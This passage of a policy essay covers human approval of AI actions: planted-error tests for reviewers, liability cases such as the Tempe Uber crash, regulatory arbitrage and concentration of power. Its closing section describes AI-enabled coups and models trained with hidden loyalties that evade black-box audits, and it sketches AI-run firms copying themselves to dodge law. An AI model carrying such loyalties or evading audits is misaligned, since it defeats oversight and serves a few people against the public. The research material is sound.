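The remaining condition is evidence that reviewers reject proposals when they should, which an approval rate cannot provide. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one bad proposal on average. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is consistent with either reviewer. Only the test with a planted command showed that the testers were much closer to the second.

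US airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. If a screener notices one and presses a button, the software tells her it was fake. Pistillo and colleagues point to a similar rule for clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose contents only the examiner knows. Laboratories that do not take part face sanctions.

Planted errors can also improve attention, because people who almost never find anything stop looking properly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who oversee a reliable AI agent also rarely find errors, and planting some gives them more to find.

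A good score on planted errors may overstate how well a reviewer catches real ones. Airport screeners, for example, are tested with a library of pictures, but real attackers are not limited to what it contains. In 2015 undercover investigators reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A firm should therefore vary its planted errors and copy some from real failures. It should also count how many good proposals the reviewer rejects, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

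The test also needs enough cases. A reviewer who misses 10% of flaws has about a 35% chance of catching ten planted ones in a row, and her chance of catching them all doesn't fall below 5% until there are 29. If she sees 1,000 proposals a month and the firm plants a flaw in one of every hundred, reaching 29 takes about three months. Reviewers of rare decisions, such as whether to release a new AI model, would need separate exercises, because they may see only a handful of real proposals a year.

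AI companies have begun planting flaws to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The study with 1,053 testers looked at hired coders answering routine requests, so it does not show how reliable the staff who investigate suspicious behaviour are.

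Planted errors also cannot test decisions that have no wrong answer. For those, a firm could give several approvers the same case, have the agent argue for an option chosen by coin flip, and measure how often the approvers chose that option. It would have to do this in exercises, because few firms would want a coin flip to influence a real decision such as an acquisition.

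## Who is blamed when the approving human had no real control?

Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine, even if managers and engineers elsewhere had more control over what it did. But personal liability can give people a reason to demand real control before they accept a post. Britain's rules for senior bankers and America's rules for company accounts offer some evidence of this.

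### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes humans who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank. They wrongly concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Early headlines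 blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, a type that Airbus had already begun replacing on other planes. As a result, the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to pilots who were used to supervising it. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Investigators listed design and training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

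Elish argues that control of aircraft has moved to automation while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot handles. Regulators also count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's, because the autopilot met its standard.

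The pilots did make a basic error, and Elish accepts that they had time to correct it. The operator also does not always take the blame. When Therac-25 radiation machines gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians had seen no sign of a malfunction, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the software. People are more likely to blame the operator when a failure is sudden and she appears to have been able to stop it. Someone who signed off on an AI agent's decision is in a similar position, because having signed, she seems to have been able to refuse.

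### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, assigned to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

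| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements each time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
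| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also designed the system to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, and had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

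Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another.

The driver could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the system first detected her. At 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled roughly 100 feet before braking. The car could then have stopped in about 70 feet at the braking rate the police thought possible on that road.

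The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The division that ran the tests had no safety department. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also set up the cars so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the videos, although it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

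Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Polk (2019), the prosecutor who reviewed the case, wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

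The Tempe crash is therefore only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death, and it was her job to do so. But Uber could have prevented it in several other ways, and the company had good reason to expect that a person alone at night in a car that nearly always drove itself would stop watching the road.

### Do human-officer rules create such posts?

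A rule requiring a human officer can create a moral crumple zone in advance if it makes the officer answer for AI agents without giving her power over them. Article 21 of Argentina's SIMOSO bill has this weakness. Firms have a reason not to give officers that power, because an officer who can stop the agents can slow down the business.

Suppose a bank makes one compliance officer answerable for 5,000 agents, each of which takes 40 actions a day. If she did nothing but check actions for eight hours, at a minute each, she would see 480 out of 200,000, or about one in 400. Suppose also that each agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of doing something that ends her career. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

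1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^5,000 ≈ 9.5%

If losing her career would cost her $2 million in future earnings, her expected loss is about $190,000 a year, and she should want at least that much on top of the normal salary. Someone close to retirement, with $200,000 of earnings to lose, would need $19,000. A bank that only wants a name on the form will therefore tend to hire the person with the least to lose, who is also the person least deterred by the threat of punishment.

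Like directors' insurance, a policy for the approving human might cover her legal costs and damages, but it could not protect her from a ban or prison. British financial firms are not allowed to pay an employee's regulatory fine or insure her against it.

A careful candidate might instead ask for the power to pause any agent and for staff to help her check the agents. That power would also make it fairer to punish her. In 2014 the US Treasury sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, for failing to cut off outlets that customers had repeatedly linked to fraud. The government stressed that he had the authority to cut them off. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

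### British bankers and "reasonable steps"

Defenders of personal liability argue that it makes people demand real control. A regulatory specialist quoted by GRIP, a compliance trade publication, says that boards lose interest when they hear about fines for companies but listen when directors themselves could be fined or disqualified.

The UK has tried this since 2016 under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they must show she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before the regime began.

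The case most relevant to AI is TSB bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked up to 1.9 million customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without testing them could be liable on similar grounds.

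Such penalties are rare. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reported 34 investigations by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and one successful case, against Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 he was penalised again, for a lack of openness and integrity with the FCA about his dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Neither case was about failing to supervise a system. Investigations have increased since then. Of 45 individuals the FCA began investigating between November 2024 and July 2025, seven were senior managers, including three chief executives, according to the law firm Ashurst.

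The regime could still change behaviour without many penalties. About 95% of the firms surveyed for the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell a regulator that its rules work.

AI makes it harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), the FCA's July 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance found the regime generally robust when AI supports human decisions, but under more strain when AI acts within set limits and people only monitor it. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains that in the second case, the responsible manager may be easy to identify but may struggle to exercise control, or to prove that she did.

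A committee of MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers over harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, but they did little to clarify what it expects, according to the lawyer David Rundle in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Managers therefore cannot blame the agent, but they still need to know how much checking is enough.

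The government and regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden. Under the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms could make some senior appointments by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval first. The bill, which was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July, would also remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities, though regulators could still demand them. Regulators should keep the statements, because they could list which AI agents a manager oversees and which she can stop. The law firm CMS does not expect the reforms to address the gap between what AI decides and what managers can control.

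### Executives who certify the accounts

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's financial reports. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

The word "knowingly" protects executives who were deceived, but it also gives executives a reason to stay ignorant. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under this provision. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

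Another part of the Act partly closes this gap by requiring executives to certify that they have set up controls to bring them important information and have recently evaluated those controls. A similar rule for AI could require an officer to certify each quarter that she had reviewed a sample of the agents' actions and tested whether she could stop them. If she certified this without doing either, it would be harder for her to plead ignorance.

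Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies manipulated their earnings less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to meet a profit target. The Act also tightened auditing, and the scandals had frightened people, so the study doesn't show how much of the change came from the certificates.

Many finance chiefs responded to the Act by making managers below them certify their own parts of the accounts. The practice supports the argument that people who face personal liability demand better information, but it also passes some of the liability down the hierarchy. In an AI-staffed company, the chain of certificates would end with the lowest-ranking human, who might be certifying the work of thousands of agents.

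### Who should be liable instead?

Protecting that person entirely could create the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for a harm because nobody intended or foresaw it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people online for errands that turn out to be part of a crime. Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for both users and hired workers when the risk is common knowledge. This could close the responsibility gap but make the workers a moral crumple zone, since a courier may know less about the plan than anyone else involved.

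The Missouri House's *HB 1769*, as introduced, would bar AI from serving as a company officer and void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system. It would also let courts hold parent companies liable if they deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay for the harm its AI caused. But the bill makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible, and an employee who approves an agent's work might count as a user. The bill should say that her employer is responsible for what she approves unless she broke its rules.

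The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a model bill for US states, focuses on the developer. It would treat the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers, who could never defend themselves by claiming that a model "acted on its own". It would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its business customers. Courts would divide liability among developers, distributors and deployers according to how much each contributed to the harm, but a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. If a court found a developer 70% responsible for a $10 million loss and a bank 30% responsible, the victim could collect all $10 million from the bank, which would then have to recover $7 million from the developer.

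This comes closer to matching liability with power, but it covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would miss a dangerous model trained with fewer. The developer also has little control over whether a bank gives one compliance officer 5,000 agents to watch. The bank should bear liability for that choice, just as Delaware's draft makes an AIC's owner liable in some cases. Uber paid a settlement in the Tempe case, but Vasquez was convicted, and civil liability would not have changed who faced criminal charges.

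Compulsory insurance helps victims when the company cannot pay. It can also reward firms for giving humans real control. If a firm's agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, an insurer needs to charge at least $1 million a year. If giving the compliance officer a working stop button halves that chance, the insurer could charge $500,000 less. However, insurers have few past claims to base such estimates on, so they may exclude the worst risks.

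A protected right to refuse would let the officer decline to approve an agent's action without losing her job, though it would help her little if she could not tell which actions to refuse. A superior who overruled her would have to sign in her place and take over the liability. Sarbanes–Oxley already protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud, and Staley's first fine shows that a regulator will sometimes punish an executive who pursues a whistleblower.

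These remedies work better together. The company and its insurer could compensate victims whether or not any individual was at fault, and the officer could be personally liable only for failing to use powers she actually had. The officer with 5,000 agents would be liable for never sampling their work or for ignoring an alert, but not for one bad action among 200,000 that she had no reason to suspect.

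## What do these rules cost, and can firms escape them by moving?

Human approval adds little delay when decisions are rare or slow anyway, but it can take up most of the time in work that AI has otherwise made much faster. A firm then has a strong reason to drop the approvals or move somewhere that does not require them. Registering in another state or country can free a company from rules about who sits on its board, but usually not from rules about how it treats local customers and workers.

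### The cost of delay

When machines speed up part of a job, the remaining part limits how fast the whole can go. The engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If human steps took a share h of the original time and AI agents make the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here is the result for a job that used to take 100 days, with agents 100 times as fast as the people they replaced:

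| Human steps | Agents' work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.9 days | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 5 days | 0.95 days | 5.95 days | 17 times |
| 1 day | 0.99 days | 1.99 days | 50 times |
| None | 1 day | 1 day | 100 times |

If AI agents finish the work in one day, a firm that adds five days of approvals takes six times as long as a rival with none. If the agents became ten times faster, the firm would save less than a day and take about 50 times as long as its rival. Better AI therefore makes the same approvals a greater competitive disadvantage. Pistillo and colleagues expect the pressure to drop approvals to be greatest among the leading AI companies, which believe that an early lead could become permanent.

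The formula assumes that the agents stop while a person decides, and that people take as long as they always did. But agents can continue work that doesn't depend on the decision, and a firm can keep someone on duty so that a half-hour review doesn't wait until morning.

The best-known measurement of waiting comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Taken literally, removing every wait would make sessions five times as fast. (Fortune gave a different version, in which waiting for people causes 80% of session delays.)

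But most of that waiting may have little to do with careful approval. SyFI TraceLab, at the University of Washington, measured how long two coding agents waited for their users' next message. Half the replies came within about 86 seconds and nine in ten within about 15 minutes, yet the average wait was about 39 minutes. The fastest nine-tenths can account for at most 13.5 of the 39 minutes, so the slowest tenth made up at least roughly two-thirds of the total waiting time. The longest gap was 31 days. The users who took longest had presumably gone home or forgotten about the session, and a law abolishing sign-off would not have made them reply sooner.

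Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the company's report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent draws no salary, so the delay matters only if somebody needs the result.

### The cost of labour

Firms have to pay people to review the reserved actions. If a firm's agents take 50,000 actions a day and each would take a person 30 minutes to review properly, reserving 0.1% of them for humans means 50 reviews, or 25 hours of work a day. Reserving 1% means 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 30 people.

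By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, but they are not obviously freer as a result. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

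If a firm reserves more decisions for humans without hiring more reviewers, each review gets shorter. Four people working eight hours each have 32 hours in total, enough for 38 minutes on each of 50 decisions but less than four minutes on each of 500. Their judgment may also get worse as the day goes on, like that of the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had seen.

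A shorter list of decisions reserved for human review can prevent more harm than a longer one. Suppose a reviewer with 38 minutes per decision stops 80% of the possible losses from bad proposals, and one with four minutes stops 20%. If the 50 most dangerous decisions account for 70% of the possible losses, reviewing only those prevents 56% of the total, compared with 20% for reviewing all 500. The longer list prevents more only if the top 50 account for less than a quarter of the losses, which would mean the firm was bad at telling which decisions were dangerous.

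### When approval pays for itself

Some processes are slow for reasons that AI does not change. A drug company that spends an extra week deciding whether to start a two-year trial adds only about 1% to the total time.

Other approvals save more than they cost. If a manager paid $60 an hour spends half an hour on each proposal, each review costs $30. If one proposal in 100 is bad and she stops half of the bad ones, she stops one for every 200 she reads, at a cost of $6,000. Leaving aside good proposals that she blocks by mistake, the reviews save money if a bad proposal costs more than that on average. A bad building contract can easily cost more than $6,000, but a bad order of printer paper is unlikely to.

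Customers may also prefer a firm that keeps people involved. The Swedish payments company Klarna, which had handed much of its customer service to AI, started recruiting people again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a human. Its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality. This suggests that customers want someone to talk to, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay for a human approval they never see. An insurer might also charge such a firm less, but it would probably want proof that the reviewers catch mistakes.

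Firms have good reason to keep these approvals even without a law. Legislation matters more when the firm pays for the review but someone else, such as a rejected tenant, benefits. Firms also have the most reason to escape rules that require such reviews.

### Choosing which state's law applies

American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is registered governs relations among the company and its directors, officers and shareholders. A company with all its offices and customers in California can register in Delaware, and Delaware law then determines who may be a director. If California required human directors and Delaware stopped requiring them, the company could probably have an AI director.

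A 2018 California law required public companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, even if the companies were registered elsewhere. A judge struck it down in 2022 as discriminatory, so the case never established whether California could regulate the boards of companies registered in Delaware in this way.

Companies do move for friendlier law. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its registration to Texas. (Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the package.) In 2025 Texas let public companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock from suing on the company's behalf. Tesla promptly adopted the threshold, so a shareholder needed stock worth more than $30 billion to bring such a suit. Other companies left for Nevada, where directors generally owe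 damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law.

Delaware responded within months, in March 2025, by making deals with controlling shareholders harder to challenge and narrowing the records that shareholders can demand. Most large companies have stayed there, but the episode shows that a state that depends on fees from companies will change its law to keep those companies.

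Legal scholars have debated since the 1970s whether such competition is harmful. William Cary thought states would compete to please managers. Ralph Winter replied that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers have reason to choose good law. The evidence is mixed. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies registered in Nevada were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts they later had to correct, although careless companies may prefer Nevada.

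Winter's argument is much weaker for rules that protect outsiders. Shareholders lose money when directors cheat them, but they may gain when a company harms its neighbours without penalty. So they would have no reason to pay less for shares in a company whose AI agents save money at a tenant's expense.

So far the competition has not changed the human-director rule. Nevada, like Delaware, still requires directors to be natural persons. This may only be because no important company has yet wanted anything else.

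### Ships and their flags

Shipowners have used this kind of escape on a large scale. The country where an owner registers a ship, its flag state, sets most of the rules on safety, crew numbers and working conditions. From the 1920s, American owners moved ships to Panama's registry, partly to avoid higher wages and Prohibition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register nearly half of the world's shipping by tonnage, although most of the owners are based elsewhere. People call these registrations flags of convenience.

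The flag states stayed in the business, but coastal countries began inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Under a 1982 agreement, European port authorities share inspection results, check ships from flags with bad records more often, and can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have since done well in the port authorities' rankings, which suggests that a registry can meet a decent standard and remain popular with shipowners.

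Port inspections work because a cargo ship has to dock somewhere. Tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil avoid strict ports, switch flags repeatedly and sometimes claim the flag of a country that never registered them. An AI-run firm that needs no European customers would be similarly hard for Europe to regulate.

### Companies run by code

A few places already register DAOs, the organizations whose rules are written into software. Wyoming has recognized them as a type of LLC since 2021. Since a 2022 amendment, its statute has given management to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules on a blockchain. The members must be able to update the programs, and a DAO that does nothing for a year dissolves. The Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022 that requires large holders of voting rights to be identified.

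Neither law was written for AI agents that negotiate and plan. A typical smart contract does something much simpler, such as releasing money once enough members have voted. But an organization could write a contract that pays whatever an AI agent requests. The members could still change the code, but they might never look at it.

### Are Delaware and Argentina racing to loosen the rules?

Argentina and Delaware both want to attract AI-run companies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered unregulated AI, low taxes and a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Shareholders could also choose which governance law to apply. Sponsors of the Delaware proposal warn that AI-run business will otherwise go offshore, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their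 own legal identity* notes that other places copied the state's earlier inventions, such as the series LLC.

Argentina's bill and Delaware's draft are stricter than their promotion suggests. The Argentine bill still requires a human administrator or representative, and Milei himself said that companies must disclose their ultimate owners. The Delaware draft removes the human board, but it adds a committee, a cash requirement and an end date, none of which applies to an ordinary LLC.

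In a race, each side would also loosen its terms in response to the other. Delaware's draft appeared four days after Argentina's bill but had been in preparation for nearly a year, so neither can have been a reply to the other. Neither is law. For now, this looks like competition to be first. It would look more like a race if Delaware dropped its cash requirement because applicants had gone to Argentina. That is easy to imagine, given how quickly Delaware responded to Tesla's departure.

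### Companies that copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp, and warn that the real danger is its ability to multiply. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold the assets.

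An M-corp would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, whereas the people running a rival company also have to consider the risk of prison. An M-corp can weaken the fine further by copying itself. Suppose one company earns $1 million illegally, sends $950,000 to its sister companies and keeps $50,000. A fine of $10 million or even $100 million would then cost the group only $50,000. Courts can often reverse transfers made to cheat creditors, but someone has to trace the money first, perhaps through twenty companies in five countries.

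*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers some reassurance by noting that a government can dissolve any corporation it has created. But the United States cannot dissolve a Marshall Islands company, although it can stop one from trading on US territory. Investigators would also struggle to keep up with new companies. Twenty investigators who each shut down one company a month would close 240 a year, while a single agent that formed one every working day would create about 250.

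*Human Indignity* (2018) described a "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to carry out an illegal goal and then disappear. Human fraudsters have long used shell companies in much the same way, as in Consett. AI would mainly make the method cheaper and faster, and leave fewer accomplices to question. Agents can be harder to count than companies, because an agent can copy itself without registration and the person responsible may not know the copy exists, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

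*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that companies are the best way to keep track of AI agents that copy themselves. It proposes an "A-corp", which AI runs but humans ultimately own, so that anything the copies do in the company's name can be traced to identifiable people. This would work well where the registry checks who the owners are, but it would do little about the Marshall Islands group if the companies in it owned one another.

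Hoel and Aguirre want every company registered or operating in a jurisdiction to have an identifiable human with real control over it. They admit they have no solution for people who take money to act as that human, or for how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. But if the law capped how many companies one person could answer for, even the use of paid fronts would slow the spread of companies run by self-copying software, because another person would be needed each time one reached the cap.

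### Rules that follow the customer

The most direct way to keep firms from escaping a rule is to attach it to something they cannot easily move. The EU AI Act covers firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. California's SB 947 protects workers in California even if their employer is registered in Delaware or Nevada. The US Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to make such rules in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere.

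How legislators word a rule can determine whether a firm can avoid it. A rule that every company must have a human director concerns a company's internal affairs, so in the United States a firm can probably avoid it by registering in another state. A rule that a human must approve every refusal of a Californian's insurance claim concerns what the company does to a customer, so it applies wherever the company is registered. This is why sign-off rules and licensed acts are harder to escape than human-officer rules. A state could still require a human officer by making one a condition of a licence to sell insurance there, as financial regulators already do with some posts.

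Market-access rules also have limits. A firm can leave a small market, as the therapy app Ash did when it blocked users in Illinois. It can also ignore a penalty if it has no assets to seize in the place that imposed it. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority then said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, which it could not have done with an M-corp because an M-corp would have no directors.

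Regulators can also pressure the businesses that such a firm depends on. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that new FATF standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. That would be a serious obstacle for a firm that sells to ordinary customers, but less so for one that earns and spends cryptocurrency.

Mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's approvals, spares honest firms from seeking approval in every country. It is safe only if the countries first agree on a minimum standard. In *Centros* (1999), the EU's highest court held that Denmark had to let a British company open a branch, even though its Danish owners had registered it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement and planned to trade only in Denmark. *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2008) counted more than 67,000 companies that people from other EU countries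 set up in Britain between 2003 and 2006. In 2008 Germany, which had required €25,000 of capital for a private company, introduced a version that required only €1. If countries recognized each other's AI-run firms on the same terms, the rules of the least demanding registry could become the standard for all of them.

A treaty could set that minimum. Under the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, other countries can collect the missing tax if a company's home country does not. A treaty on AI-run firms could similarly let any country where a firm trades require a responsible human if the country of registration had not. But in January 2026 the countries in the tax agreement agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions, after the United States had threatened retaliatory taxes. Many of the leading AI companies are American too, so a treaty on AI-run firms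 could easily end up with the same exception.

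## Does reserving authority for humans concentrate power in a few of them?

It can, if AI agents carry out an organization's work and only a few people make the reserved decisions. Those people can then direct the whole organization without other people's cooperation. Most rules that require a human to decide do not limit how much one human may decide. Dividing the reserved decisions among people who answer to different bodies reduces the danger, and AI agents that refuse illegal orders might also reduce it.

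### Why leaders need other people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The troops did not, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. He commanded the army, but his plan depended on soldiers who were unwilling to carry it out.

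Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real commanders watch one another, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together. If obedient AI agents replaced all twenty, the leader would not have to persuade anyone. Lesser abuses would become easier too, such as hiding a dangerous defect, which today requires engineers, lawyers and accountants to keep quiet.

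### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument and describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Davidson also discussed the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

A head of government or a general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look reasonable, because the systems could be cheaper and spare soldiers' lives. If the leader then gave an illegal order, few people would be left who could refuse it.

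Someone inside an AI company could instead build a hidden loyalty into its models. The models would behave normally in tests and serve that person later, for example after an army had installed them in its weapons. Companies use current models to help build the next ones, so a model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to later models.

A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models to themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, while their opponents relied on human advisers or weaker models.

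In all three routes, the AI obeys the plotters. A leader who openly controls the agents could comply with a sign-off rule by personally approving every important action.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to enforce rules against such uses, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several groups. They want governments to oversee the leading AI projects, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. There may be few such suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

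Hidden loyalties are also hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models of three sizes narrow secret loyalties, then tested them with methods that do not look inside the model. Auditors detected more of the loyalties once they knew whom the model served, but still missed most of them. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the examples that taught the loyalty. But an outside regulator seldom sees that data, and the person who planted the loyalty may control access to it.

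Nobody has a reliable estimate of the overall risk. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. That number rests largely on intuition, so the paper's ranking of the routes to that outcome is more useful. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%, which is low mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it. If that is right, reserving decisions for public officials is not automatically safer than reserving them for executives.

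Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power even if its AI has no goals of its own, particularly if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. When she wrote in June 2026, the top three companies were within a few months of one another, which presumably limits what any of them could do alone.

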